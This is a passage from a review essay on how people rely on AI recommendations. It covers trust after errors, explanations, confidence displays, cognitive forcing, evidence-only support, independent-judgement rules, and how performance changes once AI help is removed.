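Ahn and colleagues also found that when people had moved towards the AI's estimate and their own first estimate turned out to be closer, they gave the AI less weight for the next couple and made a larger error on it. The group without feedback showed neither pattern clearly. This analysis was exploratory, so it deserves less confidence than the main result, but it fits the idea that people overreact to single failures. A couple can match even when the AI's estimate of a 30% chance was reasonable, so one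 such surprise is weak evidence against a system that is usually right.

### Who leaves and who stays

Together, these experiments suggest that users will stop using a recommender after an error only if they learn of the error, take it as a sign of what the recommender will do next, and have an alternative they think is better.

| Users | How they could learn of errors | Their alternative | What happened |
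|---|---|---|---|
| Dietvorst and colleagues | True result after each practice prediction | Their own predictions or another person's | Chose the better model less often |
| Ahn and colleagues, with feedback | Outcome after each couple | Their own first estimate | Relied more overall, less after harmful advice |
| Nourani and colleagues, experienced | Their own knowledge | No decision to make | Trust fell as errors appeared |
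| Nourani and colleagues, novices | Partial knowledge at best | No decision to make | Trust stayed high |
| Jones and colleagues, unhelpful adviser, with feedback | Right answer after each question | An answer they doubted | 61% still followed it |
| Jones and colleagues, unhelpful adviser, with feedback | Right answer after each question | An answer they were sure of | 21% still followed it |

The last two rows suggest why outcome feedback alone may not stop novices from following bad advice, although the rows come from different experiments whose fifth questions also differed in other ways. A beginner who learns that the software was wrong four times may still have no better basis for a decision. Players in the oil-drilling game also saw results at once, but they soon had good alternatives of their own and did well even with poor recommendations.

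Skill helps users see errors and find alternatives, but it can also make them give up on the system too early. In Ahn and colleagues' experiments, some people turned away from an AI that was better than they were because their own guess had beaten it once.

People often don't change their stated beliefs about an AI's reliability, even after immediate and unambiguous feedback. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people worked with an AI on grammar, travel planning and questions about images. After each of 30 decisions, they learned whether the AI had been right and reported, from 0 to 100, how likely it was to be right in future. In 67% of cases, the report did not change. On average, reports changed by about half as much as they would have under a Bayesian model, but when they did change, the change was almost as large as the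 model's.

People may thus revise their beliefs in occasional jumps. But Biswas and colleagues warn that people may also leave a report unchanged because their belief changed too little to bother entering. That is plausible, because many of the changes should have been tiny. If a user expects 80% accuracy and gives that belief the weight of 10 past recommendations, one more success should raise the figure by less than two percentage points, and one failure should lower it by about seven. People were more likely to change their report after larger surprises.

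### Getting trust back

Researchers know much less about how reliance recovers once a system improves. Nourani and colleagues' experiment comes close to testing this, because the experienced participants who saw the wrong names first saw the system make 21 mistakes and then none. Only eight of these 27 people said afterwards that their trust had risen. Eleven said they had not trusted the system at all, and five said their trust had fallen. One participant noticed that the system had become much more accurate but thought its early mistakes too scandalous to forgive.

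The participants were too harsh if someone had repaired the system halfway through, because then only the last 19 names mattered and trust should have recovered fully. If the errors came early by chance, the system was still wrong more often than right and low trust was correct, but the participants had no way to tell which had happened. Slow recovery can be reasonable even for a good system. In the Bayesian model described earlier, someone who expects 90% accuracy needs nine successes to make up for a single failure.

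Ahn and colleagues' results hint at faster recovery when failures are isolated. Reliance dropped after harmful advice, but people with feedback still relied on the AI more overall than people without it, so the drops cannot have been both large and permanent. The researchers followed the effect only as far as the next couple, so it is unclear how long it lasted.

*Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026) reviewed six studies of AI advice under risk or conflicting information and found little more. Only one, by Klingbeil and colleagues (2024), deliberately exposed people to AI errors. Its participants rated their trust lower after the errors but kept following the advice, and their reliance fell less than their trust.

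Fike and colleagues also draw on work by de Visser, Pak and Shaw, who argue that people regain trust differently from how they first gained it. A run of correct answers may not be enough, and users may need an apology or an explanation of what went wrong. People who blame a failure on a temporary outside cause may hardly reduce their reliance. That helps if they are right about the cause, but exposes them to further errors if the fault remains.

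Trust may also be harder to regain in daily life than these experiments suggest. Nourani and colleagues' participants had to look at all 40 names, but a cook who stops reading the recommendations after one ruins dinner will not find out if a later version fixes the fault.

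## Experiments that change how advice is presented

Users need many decisions, and usually feedback, to learn how often a recommender is right, and they can't tell from that alone which recommendation to reject. Designers have therefore tried to help users judge each recommendation as it appears. They add reasons, show the system's confidence, make users think before they see the advice, or give no recommendation.

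The test for all of these remedies is whether they improve discrimination, which means widening the gap between the share of correct advice that people follow and the share of wrong advice that they follow. If both shares rise or fall by similar amounts, people have only become more or less willing to follow advice in general.

### Four displays for used-car prices

In the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, the most detailed display raised accuracy only by making people more willing to follow the advice. Each participant judged the asking prices in 16 listings from a German website, for which three car experts had already determined the correct answers. A language model, GPT-5.1, assessed each price three times: from the photographs, from specifications such as mileage and registration year, and from both together. The third assessment was the overall advice, and the researchers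 chose the listings so that this advice was right for 12 of the 16.

Each of four displays went to 60 people. The shares in the table follow from the published outcomes.

| Display | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Gap in points | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall advice only | 67.8% | 56.3% | 11.5 | 61.8% |
| Overall advice and the two separate assessments | 72.1% | 63.8% | 8.3 | 63.1% |
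| Overall advice with an explanation | 71.8% | 60.0% | 11.8 | 63.9% |
| All three assessments, each with an explanation | 77.4% | 64.6% | 12.8 | 66.9% |

The gap hardly changed between the first display and the last. Even with the last display, accuracy was eight points below the 75% that people would have reached by always following the advice.

The separate assessments made people follow both right and wrong advice significantly more often. Explanations raised accuracy significantly (p = 0.025 in a one-sided test) without a clear change in how often people overrode wrong advice. But the researchers also tested whether explanations affected people's responses to right and wrong advice differently, and found no sign of a difference.

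Mishra and colleagues had expected the separate assessments to help most when they conflicted, since a conflict might prompt people to look harder at the car. But seeing conflicting assessments changed almost nothing. When the assessments agreed, seeing them made people follow right advice more often (80% of the time rather than 71%) and override wrong advice less often (25% rather than 38%). The overall advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the assessments agreed, so agreement was no evidence that it was right. Both assessments came from the same model, which could easily make the same mistake in both.

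People might still use a conflict well if it predicted errors and they had feedback from which to learn this. In this study, conflicts did not predict errors, and participants had no such feedback. The researchers also barred the combined explanation from mentioning any conflict, so no participant read why the photographs and the specifications conflicted.

### Explanations and the work of checking them

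Other studies have also found little benefit from explanations. Mishra and colleagues cite a 2022 meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues in which AI help improved people's performance, but adding explanations did not improve it further. One likely reason is that most explanations are arguments for the advice they accompany, and a system can produce such arguments as easily for a wrong answer as for a right one.

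*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) looked at cases in which people first chose the right answer and then saw a wrong suggestion. When the explanation was written text, people with no experience of AI switched to the wrong answer in 73.3% of these cases. Bar charts misled people with AI experience most often, in 59.0% of cases. Text was also the most convincing format for the inexperienced group when the suggestion was right, which suggests that it made them more willing to follow any suggestion, right or wrong. However, people who are new to a task aren't necessarily new to AI, since a novice cook, for example, may have used chatbots for years.

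Vasconcelos and colleagues used mazes to test their theory that explanations help when they make advice easy to check. Participants chose which of four exits led out of a maze, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. In the first study, half of the 340 participants saw only the suggested exit, and the other half also saw the suggested path highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, this path ran through a wall.

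In the largest mazes, 50 squares by 50, the highlighted path reduced how often people followed wrong suggestions, and accuracy rose as well. It had no detectable effect on how often they followed wrong suggestions in small and medium mazes. People in the largest mazes were probably better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones, because a general reluctance to follow a mostly right AI would have lowered their accuracy. The effort theory predicts this difference between maze sizes, since people can trace the path out of a small maze unaided.

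The format of the explanation also mattered. In a second study, people got the same path as a list of directions ("left, up, right") and had to trace it on the maze themselves. They followed more wrong suggestions than people who saw the highlighted path, and about as many as people who got no explanation. In a third study, the part of the path beyond the wall turned blue, and nobody followed a wrong suggestion. That group had only 15 people, who each got about three wrong suggestions.

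The blue path is more useful as a demonstration than as a design, because software that can detect its own illegal move shouldn't recommend that exit. Even the plain highlighted path depends on two features of mazes: the explanation always exposes the error, and everyone knows that a path can't cross a wall. The subgoal-based explanations in the restaurant game had similar advantages. But if the kitchen software recommends frying the salmon for eight minutes "so that it cooks through", a beginner has no way to check whether eight minutes is right.

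### Displayed confidence

A confidence display puts a figure such as "62% sure" beside each recommendation. Suppose the invented kitchen software, which is right at 85 of 100 steps, shows 95% confidence at 80 of the 100 and 45% at the other 20. If the figures are well calibrated, the software is right at 76 of the high-confidence steps and nine of the low-confidence ones. A cook who overrides only the low-confidence recommendations discriminates very well, following 89% of the right advice and 27% of the wrong.

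This cook may still do worse than one who follows every recommendation. Overriding the 20 doubtful recommendations gives up the nine that were best. If the cook finds the best action in 40% of the 11 cases where the software was wrong, as in the earlier example, that recovers only 4.4. A confidence figure is therefore most useful to someone who can compare it with their own chance of being right. A novice could still treat a low figure as a signal to ask a more experienced colleague.

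*Are You Really Sure?* (2024) found that people who saw the AI's confidence followed wrong advice less often but also rejected right advice more often, and their accuracy did not improve. The researchers suggest that people relied on the AI less in general because the confidence figures reminded them that it was uncertain.

In *Preventing Misuse and Disuse of Automated Systems*, Price (2012) had people choose a prescription drug plan with an aid that recommended one. Trust and performance were no different in people who saw a confidence display than in people who saw none, even though one display used facial expressions to make the figure easier to take in. Price doubts that people used the confidence information. They saw feedback after each choice, so they may have judged the aid by its record instead. She adds that more information will not help when a task already takes all of someone's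 attention, as comparing many insurance plans can. She criticises earlier studies for having no comparison group without a display.

The confidence figures can also be wrong. Two experiments in *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) compared a well-calibrated AI with an overconfident one. The overconfident AI improved people's accuracy by about 4.7 points less in the first experiment and 4.5 points less in the second. The loss came mainly from people following wrong advice (misuse) in the first experiment and rejecting right advice (disuse) in the second. In the kitchen example, if the software showed 95% at every step, the cook would lose the only sign of which 20 steps were doubtful.

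### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing means designing the display so that people cannot simply accept the advice at once, for example by making them give their own answer first, wait for the advice or request it. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), the idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" serve the same purpose.

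*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three versions with 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour, with about 10 options for each choice. A simulated AI suggested answers and explained them, but in a quarter of the meals it missed the main source of carbohydrate and suggested replacing something else.

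In one of the three forcing versions, people answered first and could then revise. In another, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in the third, they had to click a button to see it. The comparison groups saw the suggestion and explanation immediately. One of these groups also saw a confidence figure when the AI was unsure, but it made no significant difference. Another group had no AI.

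The table gives results for the first choice, finding the ingredient to remove. The last row is a rough calculation from the published averages.

| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed wrong advice | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right when the AI was right | 40% | 72% | 67% |

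Forcing does well on the test. People followed 16 points less of the wrong advice and, by this calculation, only about five points less of the right advice, so the gap between how often they followed right and wrong advice grew from about eight points to 19. Overall accuracy barely changed, because right advice was three times as common as wrong advice and the small loss from following less of it offset the large gain from following less wrong advice. Even with forcing, people who saw wrong advice did much worse than people who saw none.

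The three forcing versions did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show that answering first works better than the other two. In most of the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, participants answered alone before they saw the advice, which is a form of cognitive forcing. Those studies may therefore understate how much wrong advice people follow when it is on the screen from the start.

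Participants rated the system as more complex with forcing (2.95 out of 5, against 2.64 when advice was shown at once) but did not find the task any harder. Their trust in the AI and their wish to use it often were slightly lower, though not significantly. The drop was significant only among people who said they enjoyed effortful thinking, who also gained most from forcing. When the AI was wrong, the share of their answers with both ingredients correct rose from 2% to 11%. Among the other participants it rose from 3% to about 6%, which could be due to chance. Buçinca and colleagues worry that forcing could widen the difference between the two groups. They suggest using it only for the few decisions where it is likely to change the result.

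Results in other tasks are mixed. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* showed people only part of an explanation, so they had to work out the rest. This reduced overreliance in two tasks, finding the shortest path through a network (264 people) and correcting spelling and grammar (210 people). But *AI Watchdog* (2026), summarizing earlier experiments, reports that partial solutions reduced reliance on wrong answers less than complete ones did. That fits the maze results, since a complete path is easier to check. *AI Watchdog* also cites a study of 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three forcing methods failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations, particularly among people who did not enjoy effortful thinking.

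### Evidence without a verdict

*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) proposes a more radical remedy, called evaluative AI, which removes the recommendation. The user names a possible answer, and the system gives the evidence for and against it. The system may also rule out unlikely answers or propose new ones, but it doesn't have to choose the best one. Miller hopes that people will rely on the evidence if they aren't given a recommendation.

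*From Evidence to Decision* (2024) ran two experiments comparing evidence for each possible answer with a recommendation plus explanation, and with an explanation alone. People given the evidence were more accurate than people given recommendations. They over-relied less but under-relied slightly more. If the system was usually right, a general reluctance to use it would have lowered their accuracy, so they were probably also better at telling right advice from wrong. They used the evidence more, and their existing knowledge less, than the other groups did. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) found that giving people evidence this way did not lengthen their decisions.

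That is promising for novices, who have little knowledge to draw on, but they also depend on the evidence being sound. In *Can Less Be More?*, de Vries, Franke and Schrills tested this with broken forearms in children. Ten medical students without specialist training in paediatrics and 11 doctors used two systems. One recommended a diagnosis and treatment and gave reasons for its choice, while the other gave feedback on the user's own ideas. The researchers planted errors in both systems' assessments of how far the bone had shifted.

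The researchers found no significant difference between students and doctors in how the change of system affected them, but they report that the students, unlike the doctors, seemed to cope worse with the faulty cases when they had no recommendation. With 21 people and only a few cases each, this could easily be chance. The note under their results table also gives the plus and minus signs the opposite meaning from the text, which would reverse the finding. Still, it is plausible that a student who cannot read an X-ray well might propose a wrong diagnosis and then accept faulty evidence for it.

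A fact-checking study, *Show me the evidence* (2026), gave people the evidence alongside the AI's advice and explanation. People who made more use of the evidence tended to trust the system less, while those who made more use of the explanations tended to trust it more. This is a correlation, so reading the evidence may have made people sceptical, or sceptical people may have been more likely to read it.

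### Combining independent judgements

Users do not have to judge the advice if a fixed rule combines their answer with the system's. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) examines such a rule for questions with two options. A person and an AI answer separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person decides, also without seeing the AI's answer.

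This amounts to a majority vote of two people and an AI. Suppose that each person is right with probability h and the AI with probability a, and that their errors are independent. The final answer is right if the first person and the AI are both right, or if exactly one of them is right and the second person is right as well:

Probability of a right answer = ha + h(1 − a)h + (1 − h)ah

Two people who are each right 80% of the time reach 91% accuracy with an AI that is right 85% of the time. If each person is right only 60% of the time, they reach 77% with the AI and would do better to follow it every time. Each person must be right about 70% of the time for the group to match the AI alone.

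Berger and colleagues tested the rule on 10 datasets from earlier experiments, with 1,229 people and about 41,800 decisions. The datasets covered skin cancer, colonoscopy, online reviews, faked videos, news headlines and predictions of rearrest. The researchers applied the rule to every possible pair of answers that people had given without AI. In all 10 datasets, the rule was more accurate than people who had received the AI's advice, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by 4.45 points in the pooled data. It also did better than advice with explanations in 11 of 16 comparisons and about as well in two. The rule needed a second person's judgement in 22% to 49% of cases.

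The rule's advantage over advice comes from the cases where the AI was right, not from catching more of the AI's errors. The rule produced about 10 points more right answers than advice when the AI was right, which was 77% of the time, and about 12 points fewer when the AI was wrong. The difference is clearest in cases where the first person and the AI disagreed.

| When the first person and the AI disagreed | Final answer matched a right AI | Final answer matched a wrong AI | Gap in points |
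|---|---|---|---|
| The first person saw the advice and could revise | 34% | 20% | 14 |
| A second person decided independently | 71% | 53% | 18 |

The gaps are similar, so the rule mainly increases agreement with the AI. People who have already answered tend to keep their answer whether or not it is right, while a second person has no earlier answer to defend. Berger and colleagues attribute the weakness of advice to two causes: people are poor at telling good advice from bad, and they take too little of it.

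The researchers formed the pairs on a computer afterwards, so no team in these data actually worked this way. The rule also suits single questions with two possible answers better than it suits kitchen work. With five possible next steps, all three votes might differ, and a cook with a pan on the stove may not have time to fetch a second person.

### What each remedy asks of a novice

Several of these experiments used people without professional training, but most of those people knew enough to make some use of the remedy.

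| Remedy | People tested | What users need in order to benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Separate assessments and explanations | Private car buyers with some experience | Enough knowledge of cars to see when a reason is weak |
| Highlighted path | People recruited online | Only the ability to see that a line crosses a wall |
| Confidence display | People choosing a drug plan, among others | A fair idea of their own chance of being right |
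| Cognitive forcing | People recruited online | Some idea of the answer before the advice appears |
| Evidence without a verdict | Medical students and doctors, among others | Plausible ideas to test, and the ability to weigh evidence |
| Independent judgements | Both laypeople and professionals | Two people who are right clearly more than half the time |

The people in the meal experiment had no training in nutrition, but without AI they found the right ingredient 42% of the time, when guessing would have given about 10%, so they had some knowledge to compare with the advice. Forcing people to answer first or to wait does not give that knowledge to someone who can only guess.

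Independent judgement can help weaker decision-makers if they have a more accurate partner. In five sets of data, Berger and colleagues divided people into thirds by their accuracy without AI. For people in the lowest third, the rule was 17 points more accurate than advice when the second person came from the top third, and nine points more accurate when that person came from the middle third. It was about one point less accurate when the second person also came from the lowest third. A kitchen could apply the rule by having a beginner and the software choose separately and calling the head cook only when they differ.

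The participants closest to complete novices in these experiments were those who tried to spot fake hotel reviews. Without AI, people were right 51% of the time, barely better than chance, while the AI was right 87% of the time. All three comparisons in which explained advice beat the independent rule came from this task. According to Berger and colleagues' model, people given ordinary advice could have matched or beaten the rule on this task just by following the AI more often. For users like these, a display that only increases reliance can improve results, as long as the system stays as accurate as it was when designers tested it.

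## Experiments that take the support away

Getting people to follow good advice more often helps them only while they have it. To find out how people perform without support, researchers provide it for a while, remove it and then set them similar tasks. The meaning of the result depends on the comparison group.

Suppose two groups of beginners each get 50% of their steps right on the first day. One group practises alone for a week and reaches 70%. The other follows recommendations for a week, then works without them and gets 60%. The second group is ten points behind the first, but it hasn't lost skill, because it does better than it did on the first day. If it had scored 45%, it would have lost skill as well as missing out on practice.

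The ten-point gap comes from comparing former users with people who never had support. Researchers can attribute the gap to the support if they assign people to the two groups at random. To find out whether former users lost skill or never learned it, they must also test the same people beforehand. Testing only supported people before and after is weaker, because they may do worse the second time if they are bored or the questions are harder. Comparing two kinds of support, such as hints and full answers, shows which one prepares people better, but both could still be worse than unaided practice.

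Lower effort can look like lower skill in all of these comparisons. Someone who has just had software do the work may be able to solve the next problem but not bother. Researchers can check for this by counting how many problems people skip, or by paying for right answers and seeing whether the gap in performance closes.

### Fractions and reading passages

For *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,222 people online for three experiments and randomly assigned them to work with or without AI. In the first experiment, everyone solved 15 fraction problems, and the AI group had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12. The researchers had given GPT-5 the solutions, so anyone who typed "answer?" got the right answer immediately. Nobody had help with the last three problems, which served as the test.

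The second experiment began with three easy problems to measure skill, followed by 11 practice problems and three test problems. The third used reading passages with multiple-choice questions, one beforehand, five for practice and three for the test. Each experiment took about 15 minutes. People could skip any problem. There was no penalty for wrong answers and pay did not depend on results, so Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a sign of giving up.

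The table shows results on the test problems, with gaps in standard deviations.

| Experiment | People analysed | Right, AI group | Right, no AI | Gap | Skipped, AI group | Skipped, no AI | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 0.45 | 20% | 11% | 0.27 |
| 2, fractions | 585 | 71% | 77% | 0.20 | 10% | 7% | 0.10 |
| 3, reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 0.42 | 8% | 1% | 0.42 |

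All the gaps are statistically significant except the difference in skipping in the second experiment.

The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but people with AI could pass this check by copying answers. Exclusions removed 26% of the group without AI and only 3% of the AI group, so more people who were bad at fractions stayed in the AI group. The second experiment based the check on the problems at the start and lost about 12% of each group. Its six-point gap in right answers is a better estimate for fractions than the 17-point gap in the first experiment.

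Giving up explains only part of the gap. Among the problems that people attempted in the second experiment, the AI group got about 79% right and the other group about 83%. For reading, the figures were about 83% and 90%. The AI group was less accurate even though it skipped more problems, and people tend to skip those they would get wrong.

A few minutes with GPT-5 could hardly have made anyone forget school arithmetic, so missed practice and lower effort are more likely causes than lost skill. In both fraction experiments, one of the three test problems exactly repeated a practice problem. People who had solved it themselves a few minutes earlier had a direct advantage over people who had copied the answer.

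### Whether losing the AI upset people

Liu and colleagues write that they removed the AI "without warning", but they had told the AI group in its initial instructions that ChatGPT would not be available for some problems. People therefore knew they would lose it, but not when.

In the second and third experiments, the group without AI also had a sidebar of worked solutions or reading tips, which disappeared at the same moment as the AI. The change in screen layout is therefore unlikely to have caused the gap. Frustration could still have caused it, because losing a page of tips is much less disappointing than losing a tool that answers every question.

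The instructions may also have affected effort. In these two experiments, the researchers urged people without AI to take their time and encouraged people with AI to use it. The first instruction might make people persist longer even if the AI had no effect on persistence. Paying both groups for right answers on the test problems would help show how much of the gap comes from effort.

After the second experiment, people in the AI group reported how they had used the AI. The 61% who had mostly asked for answers got 65% of the test problems right and skipped 13%. The 27% who had asked for hints or clarification got 76% right and skipped 5%. Asking for hints may protect people's performance, since these groups had performed similarly on the three easy problems at the start, but this comparison doesn't establish that it does.

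But people chose how to use the AI. The remaining 12%, who said they had not used it, got 89% of the test problems right, compared with 77% in the group without AI, although both groups had practised unaided. People who decline help are probably more skilled or more determined in ways that three easy problems don't reveal, and the same may be true of people who ask for hints.

### Putting a price on help

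*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* varied how much help people used by charging for it. The 124 people in the analysis solved puzzles in which five clues determine the order of six objects. They worked alone for about eight minutes, then for 20 minutes with or without access to AI, and then alone again. Each request for help revealed the correct position of one object.

A solved puzzle earned one point, worth 15 cents while the AI was available. The researchers randomly assigned people to have no AI, to pay 0.1 points per request, or to pay 0.18 points per request. Someone who bought five positions, which determines the sixth, would spend half the puzzle's value at the low price and 90% at the high price.

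| Group | Requests per person | Gain in correct objects per minute, first to last phase | Seconds per puzzle in last phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 1.95 | 92 |
| High price | 3.3 | 1.66 | 87 |
| Low price | 6.7 | 1.32 | 112 |

Improvement followed the expected order and was largest in the group without AI. But the difference between that group and the low-price group, and the difference in requests between the two prices, are significant only by a lenient standard (a one-sided test at the 10% level). The clearest result from the random assignment is that people in the low-price group were slower afterwards. They were about as accurate as the others, and they had a reason to keep trying because they earned 18 cents for each puzzle they solved in the last phase. Their slower pace therefore looks more like a result of missed practice than of giving up.

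The study's other comparisons depend on who chose to ask the AI for help. Of the 82 people with access to AI, 33 never used it. People who made at least one request placed 3.42 objects correctly per minute in the last phase, compared with 3.86 for everyone who made none. When the researchers predicted final performance from the middle phase, their predictions were too high for people who had used AI and too low for the rest. Someone who judges trainees by their assisted work could likewise overestimate how well they will work without help.

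To separate what people could do at the start from what they learned, the researchers used a statistical model:

Final ability = initial ability + change

Change = average change + a × initial ability + b × solo share + individual variation

Solo share is the percentage of a person's time working on a puzzle that passes before they ask for help, so it is 100% for someone who never asks. The model estimates ability from both accuracy and speed and treats each as an imperfect measure. Otherwise, a person who was unlucky in the first phase would seem to have learned a lot.

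Most people improved, and those who started with less ability improved more (a = −0.53). People who spent a larger share of the 20 minutes working solo also improved more (b = 0.125, 95% interval 0.002 to 0.246). Each extra minute of solo work was associated with about 1.5% higher accuracy and 2.5% faster answers in the last phase. When the researchers replaced the share of solo time with the number of requests, they found no relationship with improvement.

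They conclude that independent reasoning matters more for learning than how often people ask for help. That is plausible, but the interval for solo share barely excludes zero and overlaps widely with the interval for requests. People also chose how long to think before asking, and patient people may both think longer and learn faster. Random assignment supports the claim that easy-to-get help slowed people down later, but it does not show that thinking first would have prevented this.

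### Four weeks of conversations about fake news

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) followed people for much longer. Of the 105 people recruited, 67 completed three sessions over four weeks and passed the attention checks. In each session, people judged whether four news items, each a headline with a picture, were real or fake. They then discussed the items with a chatbot based on GPT-4o, which presented evidence and tried to persuade them of the right answer. After revising their judgements, they judged new items alone.

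Conversations with the chatbot raised accuracy on the items discussed by about 21 percentage points. Accuracy on new items, which people judged right after losing access to the chatbot, was 15.3 points lower in week four than in the first session. Almost all of this decline came from people judging fake items to be real. Accuracy on real items hardly changed, so people had not simply become more likely to call everything real.

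The study had no group that judged news for four weeks without the chatbot, so this finding doesn't establish that the chatbot damaged people's skill. Boredom or harder items in the later sessions could have produced the same decline. Rani and colleagues acknowledge that they need such a group to identify the cause.

The judgements people made at the start of each session are a better measure of lasting skill, because people had just spent two weeks without the chatbot. Accuracy on these was 6.8 points lower in week four, a difference that could be due to chance (the 95% interval runs from 15.3 points lower to 1.7 points higher). The conversations therefore taught people little or nothing that lasted, but it is unclear whether they did any lasting harm. Based on the published margins of error, the difference between the two declines could also be due to chance.

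Rani and colleagues also looked for features of the conversations that correlated with later success. When the chatbot asked guiding questions, people tended to do better on new fake items afterwards (a correlation of 0.29) but slightly worse on the items under discussion (−0.18). This fits the idea that people learn more when they have to work out the answer. But guiding questions correlated even more strongly (0.46) with accuracy before the conversations, so the chatbot may have asked more of them when talking to people who were already good at the task.

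### A mathematics tutor that withheld the answer

The strongest evidence on the form of support comes from *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), which tested two versions of a GPT-4 mathematics assistant with nearly 1,000 students at a school in Turkey. GPT Base worked like ordinary ChatGPT, while GPT Tutor had instructions to give hints without revealing the answer. An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, describes the experiment in detail.

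The researchers assigned about 50 classes to GPT Base, GPT Tutor or no AI. The school had placed students in these classes at random, so the groups should have been similar. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, students practised with whatever support their class had, and then they took an exam without notes or laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem.

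| Group | Practice score out of 100 | Exam score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes only | 28 | 32 |
| GPT Base | 42 | 27 |
| GPT Tutor | 65 | 32 |

The scores for the two AI groups are adjusted for differences such as earlier grades. GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%, or about five points out of 100. That loss is about 0.2 standard deviations, the same as in the larger fraction experiment. Here both the practice and the exam counted towards students' grades, so low effort is a less likely explanation.

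Students who practised with GPT Tutor, which gave hints, scored more than twice as high in practice as students who used a textbook, but learned about as much. Their exam scores were almost the same, and the margin of error rules out a gain of much more than two points. Students with GPT Base had learned less but did not think so, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done better on the exam than they had.

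Whether the help was worthwhile depends partly on how often students would have to work without it. With GPT Base, they gained 13.7 points while they had it and lost 5.4 when they did not. If the loss stayed the same size and all tasks mattered equally, students would gain overall if they had the tool for more than about 28% of tasks. For a system that is down 5% of the time, the average gain would far outweigh the loss. But the loss may grow with longer use, and a system may fail just when a mistake would do the most harm.

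### When the assistant had also been wrong

Bastani and colleagues asked GPT Base for the answer to each of the 57 practice problems ten times, and it was right only 51% of the time. They estimate that students with GPT Base scored 36 points higher than students without AI on practice problems that it always solved, but about nine points lower on problems where it always made an error of logic. Many students evidently followed wrong answers that they would have avoided on their own.

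These errors had no clear effect on exam scores. If wrong answers had taught students wrong methods, those with GPT Base should have done especially badly on exam problems that resembled the ones it got wrong. The estimated extra loss for errors of logic was three points, which could easily be chance. Bastani and colleagues conclude that students did worse mainly because they had used the tool as a "crutch", and note that students' most common message was "What is the answer?"

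Missed practice is probably the main cause of the exam loss, but the analysis is not conclusive. On problems that GPT Base always solved, the estimated loss was 3.5 points, which could be due to chance. The researchers also did not vary the errors at random, so the problems GPT-4 got wrong may differ from the others in what students can learn from them.

The comparison with GPT Tutor has a similar weakness. Teachers gave GPT Tutor correct solutions and lists of common mistakes, so it differed from GPT Base in accuracy as well as in giving hints. Testing a version that gave full, correct answers would show how much the hints contributed.

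### Whether reasons teach

Perhaps people learn from support that gives the reason for a step, whereas support that gives only the answer replaces practice. This could explain these results and the apparent benefit of subgoals in the restaurant study's unsupported game. The experiments allow a rough test of this explanation.

| Support | What people received | Performance without it |
|---|---|---|
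| GPT-5, fractions and reading | Full answers if they asked | Worse than people who never had it |
| Logic puzzles, low price | An object's position, without a reason | As accurate as people who never had it, but slower |
| GPT Base | Full answers if they asked, often wrong | Worse than people who never had it |
| GPT Tutor | Hints | About the same as people who never had it |
| News chatbot | The answer, with evidence | No lasting gain, and nobody went without it |
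| Restaurant, subgoals | The action and the meal it served | Better than plain, sometimes wrong recommendations |

The evidence supports the half of the explanation that concerns answers. In studies that compared them, people who had received ready answers were worse or slower than people who had practised alone, as Bainbridge's argument predicts.

The evidence that people learn from being given reasons is weaker. The theory of guided practice predicts that former users will do better than people who practised alone, but none of these experiments found that they did significantly better. Giving hints and reasons may only avoid the harm of giving ready answers. Das and colleagues tested whether explanations could serve as training, but the restaurant players with subgoals beat only players who had received poorer support.

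The news chatbot gave reasons at length and people still did not improve, which contradicts the simplest form of the explanation. Its reasons may have been the wrong kind. Learning that no reputable outlet reported an event settles that item, but doesn't help with the next headline unless the reader can search for it. In the restaurant game, the meal's name pointed to a rule players could reuse, which was to finish the most urgent order first.

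GPT Tutor also differed from the restaurant's Manager Molly in that students had to find the answer themselves, while Molly gave players the action and its purpose. The benefit of GPT Tutor may therefore come from the work it required and have little to do with reasons. To separate the effects of work and reasons, researchers could give some people answers, some answers with reusable reasons and some hints without answers, all equally accurate, and compare them with people who practise alone. They would also need to delay the test. Apart from the judgements that opened the later news sessions, all of these measurements were taken in the same session as the support, so they give little evidence of what people can do a week later.

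### Support that was too good

Most of these experiments removed support that was nearly always right. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5 the solutions, and teachers gave GPT Tutor the answers. The help with the logic puzzles was always correct. Rani and colleagues dropped six of their 55 news items because the chatbot had misjudged them. The results therefore apply best to a reliable system that suddenly becomes unavailable.

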